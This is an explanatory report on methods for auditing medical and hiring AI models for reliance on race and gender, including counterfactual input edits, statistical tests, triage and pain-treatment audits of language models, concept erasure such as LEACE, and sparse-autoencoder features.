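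Generated scans can also help detect and reduce shortcut learning in a classifier, as Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) report in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) generates X-rays for rare combinations of age, sex and race, so that auditors can test models on groups with few real patients. Because these are new images rather than altered copies, they can show whether a model performs unequally across groups, but not how one patient's score depends on race. The generator may also be least accurate for these rare groups.

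### An order for the tests

An auditor can start with tests that need only the model's outputs, then move to tests that need access to its activations or training.

1. **Compare error rates within one hospital.** Count repeated scans from one patient together, because they are not independent evidence. A gap shows that the groups get different results and may justify a new threshold, but it doesn't show why. If there is no gap, the model may still rely on race.
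2. **Resample the test set.** Balance age, disease and X-ray view across the groups. If the gap disappears, the auditor can attribute it to these differences and should not cite it as evidence of reliance on race. If it remains, the auditor should check the labels before blaming the model.
3. **Run the frozen-network test.** Include an untrained network and one trained on everyday photographs for comparison. If the test can't recover race from the disease model at all, reliance is unlikely. A positive result is only a reason to continue.
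4. **Run shortcut testing if the developer cooperates.** If gaps grow and shrink with the encoding of race, the auditor can say that this way of training produces a racial shortcut. If they don't, the auditor should look for other causes of the gap.
5. **Use counterfactual scans if only the finished model is available.** Check that the method detects planted bias, and ask radiologists whether the signs of disease have survived. If the model's output changes, the auditor can say that it responds to something the generator changed along with race. To call that reliance on race itself, the auditor must also rule out changes in disease and in the way the image was taken.
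6. **Repeat the error-rate comparison at every hospital that will use the model.** A good result at one hospital doesn't justify calling the model fair at another.

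## Changing the attribute in the input and comparing the outputs

A *counterfactual input* is a copy of an input in which the tester has changed the attribute and held other things fixed. In a text, the change can be a single word, such as "Ms." to "Mr." on a CV. Changing race in a chest X-ray requires trusting an image generator. The test needs only the model's outputs, so an employer or hospital can run it on a product that it can't look inside.

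### The causal concept effect

Such a test estimates the causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues measured by changing the colour of the bars. They define it as:

E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f*(*X*) is the model's output for an input *X*, and E means the average over many inputs. For gender, *C* = 1 might mean that the CV presents the applicant as a man, and *C* = 0 as a woman. The "do" means that the tester sets the value of *C*, by making a male and a female version of every CV. The tester then averages the differences in score between the two versions. Without the "do", the formula would compare the CVs that men sent with the CVs that women sent, and the result would include any differences in their jobs and degrees.

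For one applicant, the effect is the output for the edited CV minus the output for the original. These individual effects can matter even if their average is zero. If "Mr." adds five points to engineers' scores and subtracts five from nurses' scores, and the two jobs are equally common, the average effect is zero even though gender affects every score.

### Total and direct effects on a CV

Suppose families in some country spend more on educating sons than daughters. A woman applying for a job there might have had a different degree if she had been a man. The *total effect* of gender on the model's output includes such consequences, while the *direct effect* is the change in output when only the gender word in the input changes.

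A hypothetical screener gives every applicant 40 points, adds 10 for each level of education above high school, and adds 3 if the title is "Mr." Four women apply. In this example, we somehow know that two of them, Ana and Dee, would each have reached one education level higher as men.

| Applicant | Education | Education as a man | Score | Score if only the title changes | Score if education changes too |
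|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bachelor's | Master's | 50 | 53 | 63 |
| Bea | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | 50 | 53 | 53 |
| Cat | Master's | Master's | 60 | 63 | 63 |
| Dee | High school | Bachelor's | 40 | 43 | 53 |

The direct effect is 3 points for everyone. The total effect is 13 points for Ana and Dee and 3 for Bea and Cat, which averages 8. The other 5 points of that average come through education.

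If the developer removes the bonus for "Mr.", the direct effect drops to zero, but the total effect is still 5. The screener now treats men and women alike if they have the same degree, but men still score higher on average because of what happened before anyone applied. Whether that is a fault depends on which pathways the employer allows. An employer who wants only equal treatment for equal qualifications needs to measure the direct effect.

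A tester can measure the direct effect by editing CVs. Measuring the total effect also requires an assumption about what each applicant's education would have been if their gender or race had been different. Nobody can observe this, and some philosophers doubt that the question has a clear meaning. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) stress that such explanations hold only under the causal assumptions used to produce them. They suggest reporting a range instead of a single number when those assumptions are incomplete.

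Papers use the name "causal concept effect" for both direct and total effects. Goyal and colleagues measure a direct effect by changing one concept and leaving all the others as they were. They point out that this can fail if two concepts exclude each other, as "male" and "pregnant" usually do. Toker and colleagues measure a total effect by letting the change spread to other concepts. Two published causal concept effects for gender may therefore not be comparable.

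### Labels, pronouns, names and rewrites

There are several ways to change gender or race in a text, and each has its own weakness.

| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "a 38-year-old White man" becomes "a 38-year-old Black man" | Real documents rarely state it this way, and the model may be unusually careful when they do |
| Pronoun | "he" becomes "she" | There is no equivalent for race, and other clues may still point to the old gender |
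| Name | "Greg" becomes "Jamal" | Names also suggest age, class and region, and the model may not connect the name with a race |
| Rewrite by a language model | "Change the applicant to a woman" | The rewrite may alter other details |

Changing an explicit label isolates the attribute best because nothing else in the text differs. But developers train models to handle protected attributes carefully, so a model's output might stay the same when the label changes and still differ when a name changes.

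Names are more realistic, but using only one name per group can mislead. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate the pain of patients who differed only in name, with two names for each combination of race and sex. One model, Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate everyone's pain slightly higher than a White man's, but the difference came almost entirely from one of the two White male names. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the audit, the results would have suggested a racial pattern that probably wasn't there. The differences are tiny and Young and Matthews didn't test them formally, so the example illustrates a risk of the method more than it establishes an effect of either name.

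A useful control is to swap one name for another associated with the same race and gender, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If this changes the output as much as swapping Keisha for Emily, the model may be reacting to particular names rather than race.

Sometimes the text has to be rewritten, because gender can run through all of it ("my wife", "as a father of two"). But language models usually change more than they were asked to. In one example from Toker and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote an interview with a male psychiatric nurse and then a version in which the nurse was a woman in intensive care. The change of department was deliberate, because their causal model lets gender affect it. But GPT-4o also changed the nurse's training without being asked. The man had first trained as a registered nurse, while the woman had trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start. A model that judges nurses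 might react to that difference.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions of patients to swap or remove their gender, or to make the tone more emotional or more uncertain. Five models then decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. To exclude rewrites that had altered the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0.

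The check removes the worst rewrites, but the result is still hard to attribute to gender. Those averages combine changes of gender with changes of tone. The benchmark also has no rewrites in which GPT-4o rephrases the text without changing gender or tone, so some of the drop may come from the rephrasing itself.

### When cues disagree

If these methods all measured the model's response to race, they should lead to similar conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked for advice on questions where race and gender shouldn't matter, such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, and whether an employer had broken the law. The researchers signalled the user's race through a label, a first name, an earlier conversation, or African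 American English, and the user's gender through the first three.

The choice of cue mattered more than the choice of race. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of about 0.98 when the cue was the same but the race differed, and about 0.66 when the race was the same but the cue differed.

Tonneau and colleagues then compared the direction of bias across nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, by margins too large to be explained by chance. Gender cues also conflicted in eight of the nine. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, because nobody knows the true direction of the bias, or whether there is one.

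One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't infer the attribute from the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users from a label 99% of the time, but from a name only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. If changing the name doesn't change the output, the reason may only be that the model didn't connect the names with a race.

By contrast, OLMo2-7B never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than any other model's. The wording itself probably caused the difference. This could still harm Black users who write in the dialect, and instructing the model to ignore race might not help them.

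*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue and also found that they produced different gaps between groups, although average responses were strongly correlated. Explicit cues produced more bias than implicit ones. This is evidence against the idea that a label mainly makes models more careful, though the effect could differ between tasks.

A tester should therefore use more than one cue and several names per group, and report the results for each cue separately. If a CV screener's output changes with "Mr." but not with "Greg", averaging the two would hide that difference, which is the most useful part of the result.

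### Testing explanations against known effects

Many explanation methods try to estimate the effect of gender or race without making a perfect counterfactual copy. To test these methods, researchers need cases where they know the true effect. LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, creates such cases from three synthetic datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants.

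1. The researchers write a causal model. In the CV data, for instance, gender, race and age affect education, which affects work experience, and so on.
2. They draw a set of values from this model, and GPT-4o turns it into a text. A template and a fictional persona make the texts more varied.
3. They change one value, such as race, and work out what else changes as a result.
4. GPT-4o writes the text again with the new values and the same template and persona.
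5. The model under test reads both texts, and the difference between its outputs is the true effect for that example.

Toker and colleagues used these effects to judge eight explanation methods on five models. Their main measure is how often a method correctly orders the effects of two changes, for example whether changing race moves the output more than changing age. Guessing would give about 50%, and the best method reached 74%. That method searches a collection of existing texts for the three that most resemble the original but have the other value of the concept, then compares the model's outputs. It measures similarity using a network trained to predict the same outcome.

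Asking a language model to rewrite the text reached only 49%. This method had done best on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people wrote the counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues think it did well there because language models edit much as people do, whereas in LIBERTy a good rewrite has to follow a causal model that the rewriter hasn't seen.

The benchmark measures total effects, so a rewrite that changed only the gender word could measure the direct effect perfectly and still score poorly. Toker and colleagues compared four instructions on the CV data. In their table of averages, the instruction to hold everything else fixed did better than the one that let education and other consequences of the changed attribute vary, at 58% against 54%. Their text nevertheless describes the second instruction as the best. Perhaps the rewriter was bad at guessing which consequences should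 follow.

Even a method with a fairly good average can miss the attribute that a tester cares about. When GPT-4o screened CVs, the three concepts with the largest true effects were work experience, education and race. In the paper's comparison, the top three were education, work experience and age according to the matching method, and education, work experience and socioeconomic status according to rewriting. An employer relying on either list would have concluded that race wasn't among the main influences.

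The benchmark also measures how strongly GPT-4o reacted to each change. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers, so moving 20 percentage points from "recommended" to "not recommended" gives a score of 0.4. The last column gives the same measure for the outcomes in the causal model.

| Dataset | Change | GPT-4o | Effect in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
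| CV screening | Race | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| CV screening | Gender | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Workplace violence | Race | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Workplace violence | Gender | 0.594 | 1.271 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reacts weakly to demographic traits because its developer trained it to. But in the workplace data, it reacted to race more strongly than the data warranted. So a model that reacts weakly to race in one task may not in another.

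These numbers don't show how much GPT-4o relied on race itself. In the CV data, race affects an applicant's quality only through education, so GPT-4o may have reacted partly to the different degrees. Because the score ignores direction, any accidental change in the text can only increase it. GPT-4o was also not trained on these datasets, so it could not have learned how strong the effects were supposed to be.

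### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a tester swaps gender in 500 CVs, and the screener's interview decision changes in 24 pairs. In 18 of them only the male version gets an interview, and in 6 only the female version does. *McNemar's test* uses only these 24 flips. If gender made no difference, they should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

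(18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 144 ÷ 24 = 6.0

If gender had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.014). An exact calculation, which is more reliable with so few flips, gives 2.3%. Both are below the usual 5% threshold.

But suppose the tester checked 20 attributes, including gender. Even if none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one result below 5% would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the limit by the number of tests. This lowers the limit to 0.25%, and the result for gender is no longer below it.

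This doesn't show that the screener treats men and women equally. Women lost 12 more interviews than men in 500 pairs, which many employers would consider serious. The tester should repeat the test for gender alone, on new CVs. If the true rates match those in this sample, about 600 new pairs would give an 80% chance of a significant result. Testing all 20 attributes again would take about 1,200 pairs for the same chance, which is a good reason to choose the main comparison in advance.

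Finding no flips can also mislead. If the true flip rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 pairs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 100 pairs without a flip can't rule out that rate. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still compatible with no flips is 3 divided by the number of pairs. A hospital that wants to rule out a rate of one changed decision in 1,000 needs about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

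Running the same case many times doesn't replace having more cases. Young and Matthews had only six cases in part of their pain audit. Even if all six differed in the same direction, chance alone would produce that result 2 times in 64 (3.1%), so no result could stay significant after correction for multiple comparisons, however many times the models answered each case.

Finally, language models can give different answers to the same text. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs. A tester should measure this *noise floor* by running the unchanged text twice. Random flips go both ways about equally, so they mostly cancel in McNemar's test, but they can make the overall flip rate look alarmingly high.

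### Audits of emergency triage

In emergency departments, nurses commonly sort patients on a scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked five language models to do this for 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital. The two cases in each pair had the same age, symptoms, vital signs and medication, but different genders and first names. They also ran a version without the patient's name, age or gender. In the table, a flip means that the two cases in a pair got different levels.

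| Model | Flips with gender swapped | Flips with identity removed | Flips against women for each flip against men, gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews decided beforehand to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold. But with the identity removed, the two texts in a pair should be identical, so the flips in the third column should be almost entirely noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, that rate was about as high as the flip rate with gender swapped, or higher. Nemotron's 43.8% is therefore mainly evidence that the model is unstable.

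The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek's results imply about 770 flips that made the woman's case less urgent and 360 that made the man's less urgent. The difference is 4.4% of all pairs, and it disappeared when the identity was removed. For Nemotron, the difference was only 1.8%, with more flips making the man's case less urgent.

The ratio can also mislead. When the prompt told DeepSeek to reason step by step, the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but the flip rate rose to 57.5%. As a result, the difference between flips against women and flips against men roughly doubled, to 8.6% of pairs. Testers should report the number of flips in each direction, from which readers can calculate the other measures.

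The result again depended on which cue was changed. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender word and kept the name, Gemini's flips split evenly, so a test limited to gender words would have missed the imbalance that appeared when the name changed as well. For DeepSeek, changing the gender word alone produced a ratio of 1.57.

Other triage audits have looked at race. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, gave Black men an average triage level of 2.71 and Asian men 3.10, so it treated the Black men as more urgent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often. For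 some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. Extra care can do harm, since an unnecessary procedure can injure a patient and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can be insulting.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase about the patient's background to each case and compares the model's output with its output for the same case without the phrase. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore this information. Any extra text might change the answer, so a better comparison case would include an irrelevant phrase, such as one about the colour of the patient's coat.

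### Audits of pain treatment and diagnosis

American doctors have given Black patients less pain relief than White patients for decades, so language models could have learned to do the same. The pain audit by Young and Matthews is the broadest recent test of this. It covered 17 models in 24 configurations, using patients of four races and two sexes, identified either by label or by name. The models rated each patient's pain and decided whether to offer an opioid.

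None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were shown to be smaller than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than White men.

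The result for pain ratings is strong evidence that these models did not reproduce the human bias in this task, at least when they had to answer briefly in a fixed format. The result for opioids is weaker. In only 170 of the 238 comparisons of how often models offered an opioid could the data rule out a gap larger than five percentage points. A gap like DeepSeek's 4.4 points in the triage audit could easily have gone undetected here. So the two audits, which have the same authors, conflict less than their headline results suggest. They also tested different versions of DeepSeek and different decisions.

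An early version of the pain audit shows how a test's design can produce a null result. The cases originally included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. When they did, race could not affect the answer. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, diagnoses were less accurate for Black patients in four of the ten significant comparisons. Those differences disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the triage audit, the same kind of prompt increased flip rates for four of five models and made all five agree less with human nurses. A hospital can't assume that step-by-step reasoning makes a model fairer, so it should test the exact prompt it plans to use.

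Changing the gender of the role a model is told to play can also affect its answers about whether a patient's gender is relevant. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) kept the patient cases the same but told the models to act as a female doctor, a male doctor, or a doctor of unspecified gender. In more than 90% of cases, the change of role did not affect whether the diagnosis was correct. But LLaMA-3.1-8B gave consistent answers about the relevance of the patient's gender in only 59% of cases.

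Free-text answers are harder to compare than ratings. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that 91% of paired answers about dying patients should not have differed, yet most differed in content. Two answers to the same question usually differ somewhat, so a tester would again need to know how much answers vary when the input stays the same.

Even a clear difference in outputs doesn't, on its own, show why the model's answer changed. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* makes this point about its own pairs of cases, which differ in one demographic detail. If a model diagnoses anorexia in a woman and something else in a man with the same symptoms, it might be relying on how common anorexia is in each group, or on a stereotype about who gets it.

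In the pain audit, race and sex affected the answers far less than which model the researchers used and how they ran it. For the White male patient, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. For the same patient, Gemma 3 12B recommended that dose in 6% of answers when Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy on their own computer, and in 31% when they used a less compressed copy through an online service. A hospital that tests one set-up but installs the other hasn't tested the system it will use for its patients.

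## Finding and removing the attribute inside the model

An attribute is difficult to change in the input when traces of it are spread throughout it. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) deleted words such as "he" and "her" from short professional biographies. A language model trained on the remaining text still predicted the person's gender with over 90% accuracy.

*Concept erasure* removes information about gender or race from the model's activations without changing the input. The tester records the model's outputs on a set of cases, then runs the same cases again and edits the activations at one layer so that a classifier can no longer predict gender from them. The remaining layers compute the new outputs from the edited activations. If the outputs stay the same, the model probably didn't rely on the information. If they change, the model relied on something that the edit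 removed. But the edit may have missed some traces of gender or removed other information too.

### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used method called *iterative nullspace projection*.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations. As with a concept activation vector, the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the one that separates the groups.
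2. Remove the part of every activation vector that lies along this direction. The classifier can no longer tell the groups apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations. If it still beats guessing, remove its direction as well.
4. Stop when no new linear classifier beats guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Before the edit, a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%.

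The method can need many rounds. For biographies processed by the language model BERT, it used 300 classifiers, although BERT represents each biography with only 768 numbers. Each round can also remove information unrelated to gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

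### LEACE and a worked example

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed why one step can be enough. They proved that a linear classifier trained in the usual way, by minimising a convex loss, can do no better than giving everyone the same prediction if and only if the groups have the same average activations. Equal averages are enough because the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average activations, so groups with the same average activations also have the same average score.

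Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes the activations least. Its formula is:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − **W**⁺**PW**(*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is an activation vector and *μ* is the average over all inputs. **W** rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. **P** keeps only the part along the direction that separates the groups, and **W**⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from *x*.

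A two-neuron example, using four points from Belrose and colleagues, shows why the size of the edit matters. Suppose a CV screener's first neuron is 1 for experienced applicants and −1 for inexperienced ones. The second neuron equals the first neuron's value, plus 1 if the applicant is a woman or minus 1 if the applicant is a man.

| Applicant | Activations | Projection, round 1 | Projection, round 2 | Second neuron set to 0 | LEACE |
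|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced woman | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Experienced man | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Inexperienced woman | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Inexperienced man | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second neuron minus the first separates women from men perfectly, so iterative projection removes that direction first. A threshold of 1 on either neuron still classifies three of the four applicants correctly by gender, so the method runs another round. This removes the only direction left and erases all the remaining information, including experience.

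The women's average is (0, 1) and the men's is (0, −1), so the averages differ only in the second neuron. Setting that neuron to zero hides gender, but it also discards the neuron's information about experience. LEACE recovers that information from the first neuron.

Now suppose the screener's score is twice the first neuron's value, so it ignores gender. LEACE correctly leaves all four scores unchanged. Iterative projection changes every score to zero, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the screener relied on gender.

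If the score is instead the sum of the two neurons, the applicants get 3, 1, −1 and −3. After LEACE they get 2, 2, −2 and −2. Each woman loses a point and each man gains one, which exactly cancels gender's contribution. Setting the second neuron to zero gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, which removes gender's contribution but also halves the effect of experience.

Belrose and colleagues found the same kind of exaggeration in real language models. When they erased information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with a cruder method. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, and the error stayed at 0.69. A tester who erases gender should run this control too, because almost any damage to a network can change its output.

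### What a linear edit can miss

Two groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a neuron's value is −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men, with each value equally likely. The average is 0 in both groups, and the AUC for predicting gender from the neuron is 0.5. But a later layer that takes the absolute value can separate women from men perfectly.

Real activations contain traces like this. After the 35 rounds on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Jourdan and colleagues tested four language models on biographies and found that LEACE hid gender from linear classifiers but not from a two-layer network. Their own method splits the activations into 20 components, ranks each by how much it matters for gender compared with occupation, and deletes the highest-ranked ones. It hid gender from the two-layer network better than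 LEACE did, but they acknowledge that one component can carry information about both gender and occupation. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every non-linear classifier would damage the activations unless researchers knew in detail how the data arose.

These traces matter most when the tester edits an early layer, because the later layers are non-linear and can use what the edit missed. If the output stays the same, that is then weak evidence that the model ignores gender. Belrose and colleagues therefore recommend *concept scrubbing*, which edits every layer in order and fits each edit to activations changed by the previous edits.

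Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, also found that the choice of layer matters. They trained networks to read digits on striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit, while penalising the networks for encoding stripes. In one network, applying the penalty only to the second-to-last layer gave 84% accuracy on digits without stripes. Applying it to the network's widest middle layer as well raised accuracy to about 98%.

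### What a linear edit removes along with the attribute

If the tester edits the last set of activations, the model only computes a weighted sum afterward, so non-linear traces of the attribute can't affect the score. But when there are two groups, LEACE leaves such a score unchanged exactly when the groups already had the same average score. The tester could therefore have learned the same thing by comparing averages.

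A correlation between race and disease can therefore cause a false alarm here, as it can with generated X-rays. If fluid around the lungs is more common in one racial group, LEACE will change the scores of a model that relies only on the fluid.

Using the same edit to repair a model can make a fair model unfair. Suppose a model gives every ill patient a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are ill, the groups' average scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If an edit makes these averages equal by shifting each group's scores, ill patients in the first group end up 0.2 points below ill patients in the second.

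In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this. When a diagnosis and an attribute are correlated, an edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers across all patients must either destroy the linear information about the diagnosis or leave linear traces of the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

They measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which shows that the patient had already been treated. The two were strongly correlated. 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, and 11% of those without.

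| | No edit | LEACE | Version fitted within diagnosis groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| AUC for a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, a linear classifier for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, so the edit would have passed a common check. But a classifier that was also given the diagnosis could still often detect the tube. The last column shows a variant by He and colleagues that removes only the differences between patients who share a diagnosis. This variant hid the tube about as well as LEACE and damaged the diagnosis much less.

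Race is usually much less strongly correlated with disease than a chest tube is with a collapsed lung, so the damage should be smaller. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. Most of the correlations were weak, and the linear classifier's AUC fell by less than 0.02 on average.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative tweets and changed the strength of the correlation directly, by varying the share of positive tweets written in African American English. When that share was 50%, erasing race lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When it was 80%, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Part of this drop may have come from removing a racial shortcut. But 67% is well below the 75% reached after erasure when the share was 50%, which suggests that the edit also removed information about sentiment.

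Erasure can still reduce disparities. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's activations for biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The average gap in true positive rate between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, when they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. A likely reason is that LEACE equalises men and women overall but not within each profession, so the new classifier could use the remaining differences. Developers who use erasure to reduce the gap should therefore measure it again after any retraining.

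### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Erasure requires labelled examples of the attribute. A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no labels, is trained to split a model's activations into separate features. This is useful because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and its decoder approximates *h* as **W***z* + *b*. Each entry in *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of **W** is the direction in which that feature pushes the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so most entries in *z* are zero for any word.

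Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations (1.2, 1.6) from the first two features, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a strength of 2. The penalty is lower when it uses only the third. If that direction is common in the data, it may well correspond to something people have a word for.

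Researchers label a feature after training by looking at the texts where it is strongest and describing what those texts have in common, so the label depends on which texts they look at. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in a Gemma 2 model that a public database described as vehicle maintenance and repairs. In hospital notes, it responded to replacement heart valves. They had another language model write new labels from clinical text.

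### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge summaries, one per patient, through the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google. They recorded the strongest response of each of about 16,000 features, then trained a linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether the patient had reported being Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

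In both models, the most predictive feature tracked Black identity. Its strength alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "Black" and "African American", and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

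A feature that responds to these words may have no effect on the model's answers, so they tested this by *steering*, or strengthening a feature while the model runs. They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models described the patient as Black in 100% and 78% of these answers, though their written reasoning never gave race as a factor. Strengthening a "white" feature lowered the share by only 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by only 9 in the larger one.

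This is strong evidence that the feature affects the output, but it doesn't show how much race affects the assessment of an ordinary patient. Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to strengthen the feature by looking for a setting that produced many "yes" answers and still gave fluent text. The feature also responds to incarceration and gunshot wounds, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly, as well as through race.

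The comparison with the "white" features is also imperfect. In the middle layers, where the Black feature was, they found only features that responded to any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell", so they had to take the "white" features from later layers.

### Removing the feature

Ahsan and Wallace next did the opposite and set the Black feature to zero. They asked the models to invent short descriptions of patients with a given condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. For comparison, they left the feature unchanged and told the models to avoid stereotyped demographics.

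| Condition | Model | Share of Black patients | With an instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. But this task is unusually easy because race is part of what the model has to write. Removing a feature for "African American" could make the model less likely to write those words without changing how it uses race in a medical judgement.

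They therefore tried more realistic tasks. The models judged from a patient's record whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or decided whether to offer pain medication. Each case had a Black and a White version. The researchers measured the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". This time they removed every feature whose description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

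| Task | Model | Black version minus White version | Change in the score when race features are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2 billion | 0.17 | 0.01% |
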